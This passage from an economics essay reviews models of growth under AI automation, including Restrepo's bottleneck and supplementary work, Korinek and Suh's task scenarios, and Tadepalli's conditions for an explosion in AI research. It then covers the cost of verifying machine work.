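| 5% | no | 23 | 15 | 6 | 4 |

With σ at 0.5 or more, most of the combinations allow at least two decades of such growth. With σ at 0.3 and today's level of automation, only one does, the one in which people keep 1 percent of tasks and all the freed workers can do them. If people kept 5 percent, fast growth could last at most 11 years. That would still be a takeoff by any ordinary standard, though a short one, because output would be more than eight times its 2023 level when the fast growth ended.

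## The case that no growth-limiting work stays human

The growth ceilings described so far all come from essential work that machines can't do. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, considers a future in which AI can do any work if it has enough computing power. People might keep some jobs forever in that future, but only jobs that growth doesn't depend on. The nearly automated economy would then eventually grow as fast as the fully automated one.

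### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Restrepo measures machines' capacity in compute, the number of calculations per second that all the economy's computers can do. For physical work, he counts energy as part of compute and assumes that AI can control whatever machinery it needs. People and AI can both contribute to any kind of work:

amount of work = human work + (compute used / α)

Here α is the compute AI needs to match one unit of human work. An infinite α means AI can't do the work.

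Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every kind of work, which is how he defines artificial general intelligence (AGI). AI can meet this definition even if it is expensive or differs from a person. An AI therapist might lack the human touch, but Restrepo argues that enough compute could make up for this with a therapist who is always available, never gets tired and knows the patient perfectly, so α would be larger but still finite.

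He also assumes that compute grows without limit. He cites estimates that the world's computers could do about 10¹⁵ calculations per second in 1980, 10¹⁸ in 2007 and 10²¹ in 2023, and might one day do 10⁵⁴.

He then divides all work into two kinds:

- **Bottleneck work:** output can't grow without limit unless the amount of this work, or the value of one more unit of it, also grows without limit. His possible examples include producing energy, feeding and sheltering people, science, logistics and national security.
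- **Supplementary work:** output can grow without limit while both the amount of this work and the value of one more unit stay bounded. His possible examples include arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support, judicial work and perhaps academic economics.

Restrepo's definition of a bottleneck covers more than weak links. It includes every task in the CES formula, whatever the value of σ. Even with σ at 2, where output has no ceiling, human work keeps getting more valuable. In the earlier two-task example, one more unit of human work is worth 0.5 at the start and about 25 once the machine task reaches 10,000. The earlier models that use this formula therefore contain no supplementary work and can't show what would happen if some existed.

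Work is supplementary only if there is a limit to what people will give up for more of it, however rich they become. For example, if diners would never pay more than $20 extra for a human waiter, a shortage of waiters would be a nuisance, but it wouldn't limit economic growth.

### Why AI takes over every bottleneck

Restrepo proves that people can't remain the only ones doing a bottleneck task. If the economy spread its compute evenly over all kinds of work, output would rise at least in proportion to compute, so output can grow without limit. Suppose that only people produce energy. Their fixed number limits the amount of energy work, so by the definition of a bottleneck, the value of one more unit of that work must keep rising. But more compute doesn't raise the value of a unit of compute in its other uses. Eventually an extra unit of energy work is worth more than the compute needed to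 produce it, and firms start using AI for it.

The argument doesn't apply to supplementary work, because the value of that work may never rise enough to justify the compute needed to automate it. If a robot waiter that diners liked just as much used $30 of compute to do work that a person would do for less, restaurants would keep employing people.

This seems to conflict with the principle of comparative advantage, by which two countries gain from specialising even if one is better at everything. In *We Wont Be Missed*, the slides for his talk on the paper, Restrepo discusses an economy where AI makes the bread and people make the wine. As compute grows, the supply of bread grows with it, while the supply of wine stays the same. If both are bottlenecks, the economy does better by moving some AI into winemaking. Comparative advantage doesn't rule this out, since a large enough country can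 make both goods itself.

The table shows when the switch happens if σ is 0.5, bread and wine have equal weights, and there is one unit of human work. AI needs 1 unit of compute per unit of bread and 100 per unit of wine, except in the last two columns, where it can never make wine.

| Compute | Output if AI can make wine | Total wages | Output if only people can | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
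| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.65 | 1.82 | 1.65 |
| 100 | 3.31 | 1.65 | 1.98 | 1.96 |
| 1,000 | 18.2 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 10,000 | 167 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Until compute reaches 10 units, the two economies are identical, because people make all the wine in both. At that point, one more unit of wine is worth 100 units of bread, so using AI to make wine becomes worthwhile even though it takes 100 times as much compute as bread.

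### Output that adds up

Once AI makes both bread and wine, a winemaker simply saves the economy 100 units of compute. People and computers then form a single pool of resources, and with constant returns to scale, output is proportional to the size of the pool. In the example:

output = (compute + 100 × human work) / 60.5

Restrepo shows that any production function with constant returns ends up in this additive form once AI does all the bottleneck work. If some supplementary work stays human, it adds a further, limited amount:

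Y = A × (Q + H) + N

Q is total compute, A is the output from one unit of it, and H is the compute that people save by working alongside AI. N is the contribution of people best suited to supplementary work that AI doesn't do. Since H and N stay limited while Q grows, output eventually grows at the same rate as compute.

An economy can therefore keep a fixed human input forever and still grow like a fully automated one, if that input is supplementary. Suppose human waiters, musicians and the like produce a tenth of output, and compute, which grows by 20 percent a year, produces the rest. Output grows by 18 percent in the first year, and its growth rate then rises toward 20 percent. After 20 years, people produce about 0.3 percent of output. A law that reserved these jobs for people would have the same effect on growth as the national board of 100,000, because the economy wouldn't need more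 of their work as it grew.

Baumol's horn players held back growth only if audiences insisted on hearing more live music in proportion to everything else they bought. Restrepo thinks live performance may be supplementary, meaning that growth doesn't depend on it. He argues in the slides that even if everyone considered some form of art infinitely valuable, it would provide rising wages for only a few people.

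### Wages and the cost of compute

Once AI does all the bottleneck work, a person who competes with AI earns what it would cost to replace them with compute. Restrepo calculates this from the most compute-intensive work the person can do, since that work saves the most compute. In the table, wages stop rising at 1.65, the value of 100 units of compute. People doing supplementary work earn less than their replacement cost, since otherwise firms would automate their jobs too. So even if their jobs are secure, their wages can't keep rising with output.

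Labour's share of income therefore falls towards zero, the opposite of Growiec's result for an economy with a human-only sub-task. The fall might take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain does 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ calculations per second. If AI needed as much compute as a brain, matching 3.6 billion workers would require 36,000 to 3.6 million times the computing capacity of 2023. Reaching that capacity would take roughly 24 to 35 years at the pace of growth between 2007 and 2023. Until then, most income could still go to labour.

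Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level in an economy without AI. If they did, a representative group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce, and earn more there. The proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the zone also needed land, it would have to compete with the AI economy for that land.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out in *Discussion*, their comment on the paper, that the result doesn't compare full automation with today's partly automated economy. In the example, suppose compute has reached 1,000 units and someone discovers how to make wine with AI. If AI needs 100 units of compute per unit of wine, wages fall from 2.00 to 1.65. If it needs only 1 unit, they fall to 0.50, exactly what people would earn with no machines. Restrepo's guarantee holds in both cases, but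 in the second workers lose three quarters of their income.

Restrepo expects such sudden losses when better algorithms determine the pace of automation. When compute is scarce instead, AI takes over gradually, and total wages rise throughout the transition. In both cases, the owners of compute eventually receive almost all income. Thompson and colleagues worry that this income could give the owners enough political power to change how the economy pays workers, and wages might then not follow the model at all.

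### If one bottleneck has to stay human

The proof holds only if α is finite for every bottleneck. If AI can't make wine with any amount of compute, or a law forbids it, output in the example never exceeds 2. Restrepo's result fails if there is even one such task, though how far the outcome departs from it depends on σ. If σ were 1, the economy would keep growing at half the rate of compute. If σ were 2, its growth rate would eventually approach that of compute, although winemakers' wages would rise without limit.

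A finite α may not be enough either, at least for many decades. Suppose AI needed a million units of compute for each unit of wine. AI would start making wine when compute reached 1,000 units, with output at about 2, but compute would have to grow another thousandfold before output reached 4. If compute grew by 20 log points a year, this would take 35 years, and output would grow by an average of only 2 percent a year. The economy would seem to have reached a permanent ceiling. Restrepo's results describe the long run, and a bottleneck that takes so much compute to automate could delay that outcome for longer than the takeoffs in the previous section would last.

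Thompson and colleagues doubt that any amount of compute would let AI replace athletes, because people value sport partly as a human struggle. But they don't think this threatens growth, because AI needs to do only a set of tasks that can raise output without limit by themselves. In their example economy, every task is supplementary because a task's value rises only up to a point as it becomes scarce. Automating any one task there is enough for endless growth. This usefully corrects Restrepo, whose definition of AGI is stricter than his conclusion about growth requires.

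It leaves open whether the real economy has such a set. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) replies to Restrepo that people will still have to verify what AI does, which would make verification a bottleneck. Thompson and colleagues also note that as people get richer, they spend more of their income on services such as health care, education and entertainment. If they wanted people rather than machines to provide these, work that looks supplementary today could become a bottleneck. Scarce materials such as rare earth minerals could also limit growth, whether people or machines do the work.

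### Whether compute keeps growing

Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given. Thompson and colleagues think it may slow, because microprocessors improved by 52 percent a year between 1994 and 2003 but by only 4 percent a year between 2015 and 2018. Specialised AI chips have kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. Better algorithms can compensate by reducing α. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45.

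Thompson and colleagues also used the ARC-AGI-2 test, which requires AI to work out unfamiliar rules, as an example of work that might need far more compute. The best AI score was then 16 percent, while people averaged 62 percent. Later models have scored far higher, so the example is now out of date.

Their point about costs doesn't depend on that test. They cite an estimate that employing people for tasks that computer vision can already do would remain worthwhile for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. If AI isn't worth using for enough work, the economy has less reason to build more computers, and compute could stop growing. This can't happen in Restrepo's model, because compute in it grows whether or not building it is profitable.

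### Research without an explosion

Restrepo extends the model to science by assuming that AI can also do every kind of research. He measures the diminishing returns to research with a number β, and in the long run:

growth of output = growth of compute × (1 + 1/β)

The 1 is the direct effect of having more compute for production. The 1/β comes from better technology, which makes that compute more productive. If 1/β is 0.32, the earlier estimate for the US economy, and compute grows by 20 percent a year, output grows by about 26 percent a year. A human bottleneck in science alone would slow growth towards 20 percent but wouldn't stop it, because production would still expand with compute.

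In Restrepo's model, output never becomes infinite and growth doesn't keep accelerating. Restrepo concludes that automating science needn't cause an explosion, because an explosion would require an exploding amount of compute. But his model leaves out the feedback in Aghion and colleagues' model, where rising output leads to more investment in machines and full automation can make output infinite in finite time. Growth is steady in Restrepo's model because he fixes the growth rate of compute in advance, so the result isn't evidence that an explosion won't happen.

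Korinek and colleagues also find that automated research has little effect in their scenarios for 2030, but for a different reason. AI in those scenarios does only cognitive work, so physical tasks still limit how fast research can go. Even in the extreme scenario, faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1 percent by 2030.

### Tasks ranked by complexity

Restrepo assumes that AI will be able to do everything. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, compare that future with one where some tasks always remain too complex to automate. They divide jobs into very small tasks, such as recognising the expression on a student's face, and rank them by the compute a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises exponentially over time. All the tasks are complements, with σ set to 0.5 in the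 simulations.

If the complexity of human tasks has an upper bound, perhaps because brains have limited computing capacity, machines eventually do everything. If it has no upper bound, the share of tasks that only people can do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

Having a few human-only tasks may make no difference for a long time. Korinek and Suh show that human work becomes scarce only when the ratio of machine work to human work exceeds the ratio of automated tasks to human-only tasks. If people keep 1 percent of tasks, that means more than 99 times as much machine work as human work. Until then, the human-only tasks don't need everyone, so some people work alongside machines on other tasks, and output is exactly what it would be under full automation, whatever the value of σ. If machine work started out equal to human work and grew by 20 log points a year, human work would become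 scarce after 23 years. The result holds only if people can move freely to the remaining tasks.

When human work isn't scarce, a worker earns only as much as a machine that could do the same work. Wages can therefore collapse before machines do everything. In one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, machines take over all tasks within 20 years, and wages rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete. In another, full automation takes five years and wages collapse after about three. In both, the economy eventually grows by 18 percent a year.

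If task complexity has no upper bound, wages depend on whether automation, which makes human work less scarce, outpaces investment in machines, which makes it scarcer. The table shows the results of Korinek and Suh's formulas with their own parameter values.

| Remaining human tasks that machines take over each year | Long-run growth of output | Long-run growth of wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% |
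| 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% | 18% |
| 12% | 18% | 12% |
| 15% | 18% | 6% |
| 20% | 18% | 0% |

If machines take over at least 9 percent of the remaining tasks each year, output grows as fast in the long run as under full automation, even though people always keep some tasks. Wages do best at exactly 9 percent. In the published result, labour's share of income approaches 100 percent when the rate is between 9 and 18 percent. That must be an error, because wages grow more slowly than output in that range and so make up a shrinking share of it.

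The figure of 18 percent depends on very high investment. People in this model save 56 percent of output because machines earn such a high return. If they saved 20 percent, the fully automated economy wouldn't grow, since all of its investment would go into replacing worn-out machines.

Korinek and Suh also simulate a burst of automation that leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapse at first because there are too few machines to make human work scarce. Wages recover from about the ninth year, once investment has caught up. In this case, the collapse in wages doesn't mean that machines are about to do every task.

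Scarce resources make the outlook worse for workers. If 10 percent of income goes to something that nobody can produce more of, such as minerals, investment eventually slows. Even if machines take over only 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, wages peak after about 10 years, and human work stops being scarce after 25.

### Jobs people choose to keep

Korinek and Suh also consider "nostalgic jobs", such as priest, judge and lawmaker, which society reserves for people even though machines could do them. They suspect that some of these jobs won't stay human, because it may be hard to justify keeping human judges if AI judges are clearly fairer.

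A government that wanted wages to grow as fast as possible could use such restrictions to slow automation to the 9 percent a year in the table. Korinek and Suh apply this policy to the economy that would otherwise automate everything in 20 years. The government doesn't need to intervene for the first 14 years, because automation isn't yet too fast for wages. After that, wages keep growing instead of collapsing. The policy reduces output only slightly at first, but eventually the economy produces a tiny fraction of what it could have produced. Both economies approach growth of 18 percent a year, but the restricted one gets there so slowly that it keeps falling further behind.

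Under that policy, the list of reserved jobs keeps getting shorter. If society instead kept a fixed share of tasks human forever, reserved work such as judging, Korinek and Suh's example, would eventually stop the economy from growing, because every task in this model is essential. Restrepo lists judicial work as possibly supplementary, and if he is right, reserving it for people wouldn't slow long-run growth. Judging is a bottleneck if more output means more contracts and more disputes that only a human judge can settle, but it is supplementary if AI can settle most disputes and people want human judges only for a limited number of serious cases.

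## Faster AI research with some tasks still done by people

Better AI can speed up AI research, which then produces still better AI. This loop doesn't have to wait for new factories or power stations, so a takeoff might begin with it. But AI research, like the economy, consists of many tasks. If AI wrote all the code while people still decided which experiments were worth running, those decisions might limit the whole loop or hardly slow it.

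### How much faster one project becomes

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, calculates how much faster a research team could make progress if AI improved and the team's budget stayed the same. (He is not the same person as Charles Jones. The two of them wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* with Philippe Aghion.) In his model, the answer depends on the share of research tasks that machines do, how productive machines are at those tasks, and how strongly the remaining tasks hold the project back. The last of these depends on σ. Written in terms of σ, his formula is:

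speed-up = [(1 − s) × h/h₀ + s × (1 − h)/(1 − h₀) × M^(−(1−σ))]^(−1/(1−σ))

People do a share h₀ of the research tasks today and a share h after AI has improved. Machines receive a share s of research spending today, and M is the factor by which their average productivity rises. As M grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero, while the first term, which comes from the human tasks, stays the same and sets the limit.

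In his example, people do half of the research tasks, machines receive a third of the spending, and σ is 0.5. Suppose AI takes over 90 percent of people's tasks and becomes infinitely productive. The first term is then two thirds times one tenth, or 1/15, and research goes 15² = 225 times as fast. If AI takes over only a quarter of people's tasks, research goes at most four times as fast.

Infinite productivity is only a limit, so the table also applies the formula to smaller improvements.

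| Share of people's research tasks that AI takes over | Speed-up if machines become 10 times as productive | 100 times as productive | Infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 14 | 59 | 225 |
| 99% | 21 | 188 | 22,500 |
| all | 22.5 | 225 | no limit |

If AI takes over 99 percent of people's tasks, people keep 0.5 percent of all research tasks. With machines 100 times as productive, such a team works 188 times as fast as today, and a fully automated team 225 times as fast. The two differ greatly only if machines improve much more than that. In the top rows, by contrast, even infinitely productive machines speed up research only a little. Benjamin Jones calls AI transformative if it makes progress ten times as fast. In this example, AI must take over about half of people's tasks to do that. He concludes that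 how many tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them.

The result also depends on the field. Thinking is nearly all of the work in pure mathematics and software design, but drug developers need experiments and particle physicists need accelerators. The first row of the table assumes that every machine improves, including microscopes and telescopes. If AI accounts for only half of the machine tasks, making it infinitely productive speeds up research by 44 percent instead of 125 percent. Growth in the whole economy depends on progress in many fields, and the slowest can hold it back further.

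The value of 0.5 for σ comes from earlier work by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, who estimated how the contributions of team members combine in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. Those estimates concern people working with people, and machines might combine with people differently. The model also assumes that a team can hire as many researchers as it can afford at today's wages. If every laboratory wanted the same few experts, their wages would rise and each budget would buy less of their work.

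### When better AI speeds up the next round

These figures describe a single jump in speed and leave out the feedback loop in which faster research improves AI again. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) models this loop as a network where progress in one field speeds up research in others. For example, better software can help engineers design chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers.

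When fields speed up each other's research, growth explodes if an improvement in one field leads, through the others, to a larger improvement in that same field. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every 1 percent improvement in software leads to a 1.5 percent improvement in chips, and every 1 percent improvement in chips leads to a 0.8 percent improvement in software. A 1 percent improvement in software then leads to a further improvement in software of 1.2 percent, then one of 1.44 percent, and so on. Neither field's growth could explode alone, because in this example neither field speeds up its own research.

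In a model without weak links, Davidson and colleagues find that growth becomes explosive once AI does 13 percent of research tasks in all sectors, or 17 percent in software and hardware research alone. Their simulation reaches a singularity in six years. These thresholds are far below the 76 percent that followed from Aghion and colleagues' condition, probably in part because the returns to research seem to be higher in software than in the economy as a whole. The measure of those returns, λ/φ, was 0.32 for the US economy, while most published estimates of a similar measure for software are around 1 or higher.

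At both thresholds, people still do more than four fifths of the research tasks. An explosion is possible only because machine work can make up for scarce human work. With σ at 0.5, infinitely productive AI that did 13 percent of research tasks could increase research effort by at most 32 percent, even if all the freed researchers moved to other tasks, so the loop would soon stall.

If σ is below 1, then, no fixed level of automation short of 100 percent can sustain an explosion, and the speed of automation becomes decisive. Davidson and colleagues also use a task model to study that speed. The required speed follows from the ceiling formula, and we can think of it as a race. Diminishing returns mean that research effort has to keep growing to maintain the pace of progress, while automation raises the ceiling on that effort by concentrating researchers on fewer tasks. Human tasks don't hold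 progress back in the long run if:

yearly fall in the human-only share > (1 − σ) × yearly growth in research effort needed

Suppose research effort has to grow by 20 percent a year. With σ at 0.5, AI has to take over about 10 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, and with σ at 0.3, about 14 percent. If automation is slower than that, the tasks still done by people limit research, and progress slows.

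For research progress to explode, automation has to speed up too, as it would if better AI took over tasks sooner. If AI instead took over 10 percent of the remaining tasks every year forever, the ceiling on research effort would rise at a steady rate, and progress could never grow faster and faster without limit.

### Two conditions for an explosion

Tadepalli builds this link into a model of AI research. The usual growth equation adds all research effort together, so in that equation enough first-year students could replace any leading researcher. Tadepalli's model instead separates two ways AI can improve. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computing, and it includes doing the same task better.

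The number of human researchers and the number of chips that run AI researchers stay fixed, so any acceleration has to come from software. Using the earlier symbols, the model is:

growth rate of AI technology = c × R^λ × A^(−φ)

human-only share = A^(−μ)

AI work per chip = constant × A^η

R is research effort, which combines all the tasks with σ below 1, and A is the level of AI technology. Each 1 percent improvement in technology shrinks the human-only share by about μ percent and raises the work done by each chip by η percent. The human-only share approaches zero but never reaches it. Progress nevertheless explodes, and technology becomes infinite in finite time, if both of these hold:

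efficiency returns = λη/φ > 1

capability returns = λμ/((1 − σ)φ) > 1

Improvements in efficiency can't replace growth in the range of tasks AI can do. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to do the work of another 1,000. Efficiency improves without limit, but AI never learns to do more than half of the tasks. With σ at 0.61, the laboratory can't do more research than about 5,900 people could do without AI, because people still have to do the remaining tasks.

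Suppose instead that AI learns to do 99.9 percent of the tasks but becomes no more efficient. The laboratory still has only 2,000 researchers' worth of work to spread over all the tasks, so it can do at most twice as much research as before. Efficiency gains are like growth in the number of AI researchers. Without them, the same amount of work goes into problems that keep getting harder, so progress slows even though people do almost none of the tasks.

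The returns measure whether progress can sustain itself. Each time the total research done so far doubles, further improvements become harder to find. If efficiency returns are exactly 1, that doubling also makes AI twice as efficient, which is just enough to keep progress at the same pace. Capability returns measure the same thing for the ceiling set by the tasks people still do. The lower of the two returns determines whether progress speeds up or slows down.

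### Measuring the human share by task length

Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate how fast the human share is shrinking. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Tadepalli assumes AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. The human-only share is the share of working hours that go to those longer tasks.

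In METR's set of test tasks, the share of hours in tasks above a given length falls by about 60 percent each time that length doubles. So if the horizon rises from 8 hours to 16, AI takes on about 60 percent of the remaining human work, and if it then rises to 32 hours, AI takes on about 60 percent of what is left.

Since 2023 the horizon has doubled every 131 days. The model holds computing fixed, so the part of this growth that came from larger training runs has to be excluded. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of the growth to better software. If so, software progress alone would reduce the human-only share by about 69 percent a year.

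That is far faster than the 1.7 percent a year that Jones and Tonetti measured in US business, and much faster than needed to match the growth in research effort. Research staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year, or 0.86 log points, and Tadepalli treats this as the growth in effort behind recent progress. With σ at 0.61, the human share has to fall by about 28 percent a year to match it. The central estimate of capability returns is therefore 3.45, well above 1. Even if σ were zero, so that machine work couldn't make up for missing human work at all, the same figures would give capability returns of about 1.35.

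Efficiency is much closer to the threshold. The main evidence is the falling cost of getting an AI system to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. Excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, this cost fell by a factor of 3.2 each year because of software. Tadepalli averages this with three estimates from training and gets efficiency growth of 0.92 log points a year, or about 2.5-fold. Dividing that by the growth in research staff, 0.86 log points a year, gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

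### What the simulations imply for human tasks

The inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of them at random from plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49 percent.

| | Efficiency returns above 1 | Efficiency returns of 1 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Capability returns above 1 | 49% | 37% |
| Capability returns of 1 or less | 7% | 7% |

The 49 percent figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, and the data are too weak to support a precise forecast, so Tadepalli says it isn't the probability of an explosion. The more reliable result is that efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80 percent of the draws. Uncertainty about the pace of efficiency progress accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether progress explodes, while uncertainty about σ accounts for only 2 percent.

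The table also allows a comparison with a fully automated laboratory. If AI could do every task, only the efficiency condition would remain, and the same equations would give an explosion in 56 percent of draws. A human share that shrinks but never disappears therefore prevents an explosion in just 7 percent of draws. But if the share stopped shrinking at any level above zero, progress wouldn't explode in any draw. In the long run, whether the share keeps falling fast enough matters much more than whether it reaches zero. This comparison is an inference from the equations, and Tadepalli considers the model unsuited to full automation, which might change research in other ways.

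With the central estimates, the laboratory that still needs people eventually produces exactly as much research as a fully automated one with the same people and chips, as in Korinek and Suh's model of the whole economy. The human-only share falls by 69 percent a year, while the growth of AI work reduces people's share of all research work by at most 60 percent a year, so human work eventually stops being scarce.

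An explosion wouldn't have to be sudden, either. Suppose AI already does most of the research, progress starts at its recent pace, and doubling research effort doubles the pace of discovery. With returns of 1.07, the model's long-run equation implies that technology becomes infinite after about 17 years, but after three years progress would be only about 22 percent faster than at the start. With returns of 0.99, the median of the lower return in the simulations, technology never becomes infinite, and progress would be about 3 percent slower after three years. The two economies would therefore be hard to tell apart for a while.

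Small changes in the data can make the explosion much faster, though. One of Tadepalli's four estimates puts efficiency growth at only 0.09 log points a year, because it counts only improvements that work equally well for small and large AI systems. The other three lie between 0.92 and 1.17. Leaving out the low estimate and keeping the relative weights of the others raises efficiency returns to about 1.26 and shortens the 17 years to about four and a half.

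Tadepalli concludes that governments that want to slow AI progress should limit efficiency gains before capability gains. At the central estimates, reducing efficiency returns by about 6 percent would prevent an explosion. A law that reserved 1 percent of research tasks for people forever would also prevent one, though perhaps a great deal of progress would come first. If all researchers moved to the reserved tasks, the earlier ceilings of 720 times (σ at 0.3) and about 134,000 times (σ at 0.61) would apply to research effort.

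### Whether the human share keeps shrinking at the same rate

The analysis so far assumes that each improvement in AI technology shrinks the human-only share by the same percentage, however small that share already is. At 69 percent a year, the share would fall tenfold every two years. If people now did half of AI research tasks, they would do 1 percent in less than three and a half years. A small group of tasks that AI couldn't learn would therefore become important quickly, and it might not be detectable in data from the period when AI was taking over easier tasks.

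The estimate of 60 percent per doubling is weakly supported because it comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. When Tadepalli includes all tasks longer than an hour, the estimate falls to about 30 percent. Capability returns would then be about 1.4 if σ is 0.61, but only about 0.8 if σ is 0.3, which is too low for an explosion. So the weak links can still prevent an explosion if both the pace of automation and σ are at the low end.

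Real research also includes projects that take months or years. A set of tests that ends at 18.5 hours may make long tasks look rarer than they are, and the human share would then shrink more slowly than the estimate suggests. When METR (2026) enlarged its test set to 228 tasks, it doubled the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours, from about 15 to 31, but only five of those have lengths based on people's completion times. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI systems could already do nearly all of the enlarged set, so it needed longer tasks to measure further progress.

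The growth of the time horizon is better established than its level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertain completion times and for people who failed a task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, although some errors could more than double or halve the horizons. Only the doubling time affects Tadepalli's estimate. METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, which could bias the trend, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test how.

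However, some doublings of the time horizon may be easier than others. Fithian (2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*) finds that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If some of the rapid growth since 2023 came from this easy stretch, the recent trend would overstate later growth. Using the slower average since 2019, a doubling every 196 days, would lower capability returns from 3.45 to about 2.3. This is still well above 1, so a moderate slowdown in the trend wouldn't change the result.

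A more serious problem is that task length may not separate what AI can do from what it can't. METR's tests mostly have clear goals and automatic scoring. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added longer and more open-ended work in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI kept improving rapidly where a computer could check the answer, but METR's staff considered none of the tests AI designed for them useful.

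If judgement of this kind improves more slowly, the time horizon could keep doubling while the human-only share stopped shrinking. Designing a useful test might take an expert only a few days, so an AI with a horizon of several weeks would count as able to do it, even if its tests were poor. Tadepalli's model can't represent a short task that AI does badly, because every task below the horizon counts as automated.

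The model also can't represent the opposite possibility, that AI becomes far better than people at choosing what to study. In the model, that would only let AI do more of the same task with each chip. Some forecasters expect better research choices to drive an intelligence explosion, so the model may understate their effect.

### Computing for training and experiments

Besides the computing that runs them, AI researchers need chips to train new models and test their ideas, and Tadepalli's model leaves these uses out. If a laboratory had ten times as many AI researchers but no more chips for experiments, each would have only a tenth as much computing for experiments. Estimates of how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips range from not at all to quite easily.

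One of Tadepalli's alternative figures counts experimental computing as part of research effort, which then grew by 1.15 log points a year instead of 0.86. Because the same progress then took more effort, efficiency returns fall from 1.07 to 0.80. Capability returns also fall, but only to about 2.6. On these figures, software progress couldn't sustain an explosion even if every research task were automated.

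A laboratory without people would need the same experiments, so a shortage of computing makes an explosion less likely in both laboratories. The shortage may also make their growth even more alike, because people are no longer the scarcest input.

Progress could still be fast without an explosion. Tadepalli holds hardware fixed because an explosion might happen too quickly for companies to build many more chips. If the number of chips keeps growing instead, software progress multiplies the effect of the added chips. With efficiency returns of 0.80 and enough capability progress, AI research work would eventually grow five times as fast as the supply of chips, measured in log points. This assumes that companies increase all their uses of computing together.

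AI research seems to have sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on unusually deep access to the company, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. AI capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

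This is good evidence that the loop has begun, but it doesn't show which laboratory Anthropic is becoming. By Benjamin Jones's formula, research could become twice as fast if machines got 100 times better at tasks they already did, without taking over new ones, or if AI took over a quarter of people's tasks and machines became about four times as productive. The first route has almost reached its limit at that point, while the second can continue as long as AI keeps taking over more tasks. To tell them apart, we would need to know how researchers' tasks are changing. Anthropic has catalogued its own research work in 378 categories, weighted by staff time, and rated how far AI has automated each one, but it has published only the totals.

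## Whether the human part can keep shrinking

In both Tadepalli's model of AI research and models of the whole economy, when σ is below 1, long-run growth depends on whether the human-only share keeps falling fast enough or stops falling at some level above zero. It would stop above zero if some of the work that growth depends on always needed people.

Checking machines' work is perhaps the best candidate for a human task that can't keep shrinking. Machines could write a contract, design a bridge or run an experiment, but a person would still have to judge whether the results were good.

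### The cost of checking

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu argue that people's time for checking will limit the economy as machines take over the rest of the work. They compare two costs for each task:

cost to automate = complexity of the task / (computing power × knowledge)

cost to verify = checker's wage × time until errors show / checker's experience

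Doubling computing power halves the first cost but leaves the second unchanged. More experienced checkers spot problems sooner, but they charge more. If a checker with twice the experience took half the time but earned three times the wage, checking would cost 50% more.

Suppose a machine uses $100 of computing to do a task, and an expert then spends $30 worth of time checking the result. If computing becomes a hundred times cheaper, the machine's part costs $1, but the whole task only falls from $130 to $31, which is about four times cheaper.

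A firm can safely automate a task only if machines do it more cheaply than people and the firm is willing to pay for checking the work. Catalini and colleagues call the fraction of tasks that meet both conditions the verifiable share. If an economy has 100 equally important tasks, machines are cheaper at 90, and firms will pay to check 60 of those, the verifiable share is 60 percent. If machines then become cheaper at nine more tasks that no firm will pay to check, the share stays at 60 percent, but the gap between the tasks machines do more cheaply and the tasks firms will check grows from 30 to 39. Catalini and colleagues expect this gap to widen. They also expect firms to use much of the unchecked work anyway, because the firms get the gains while society bears much of the risk.

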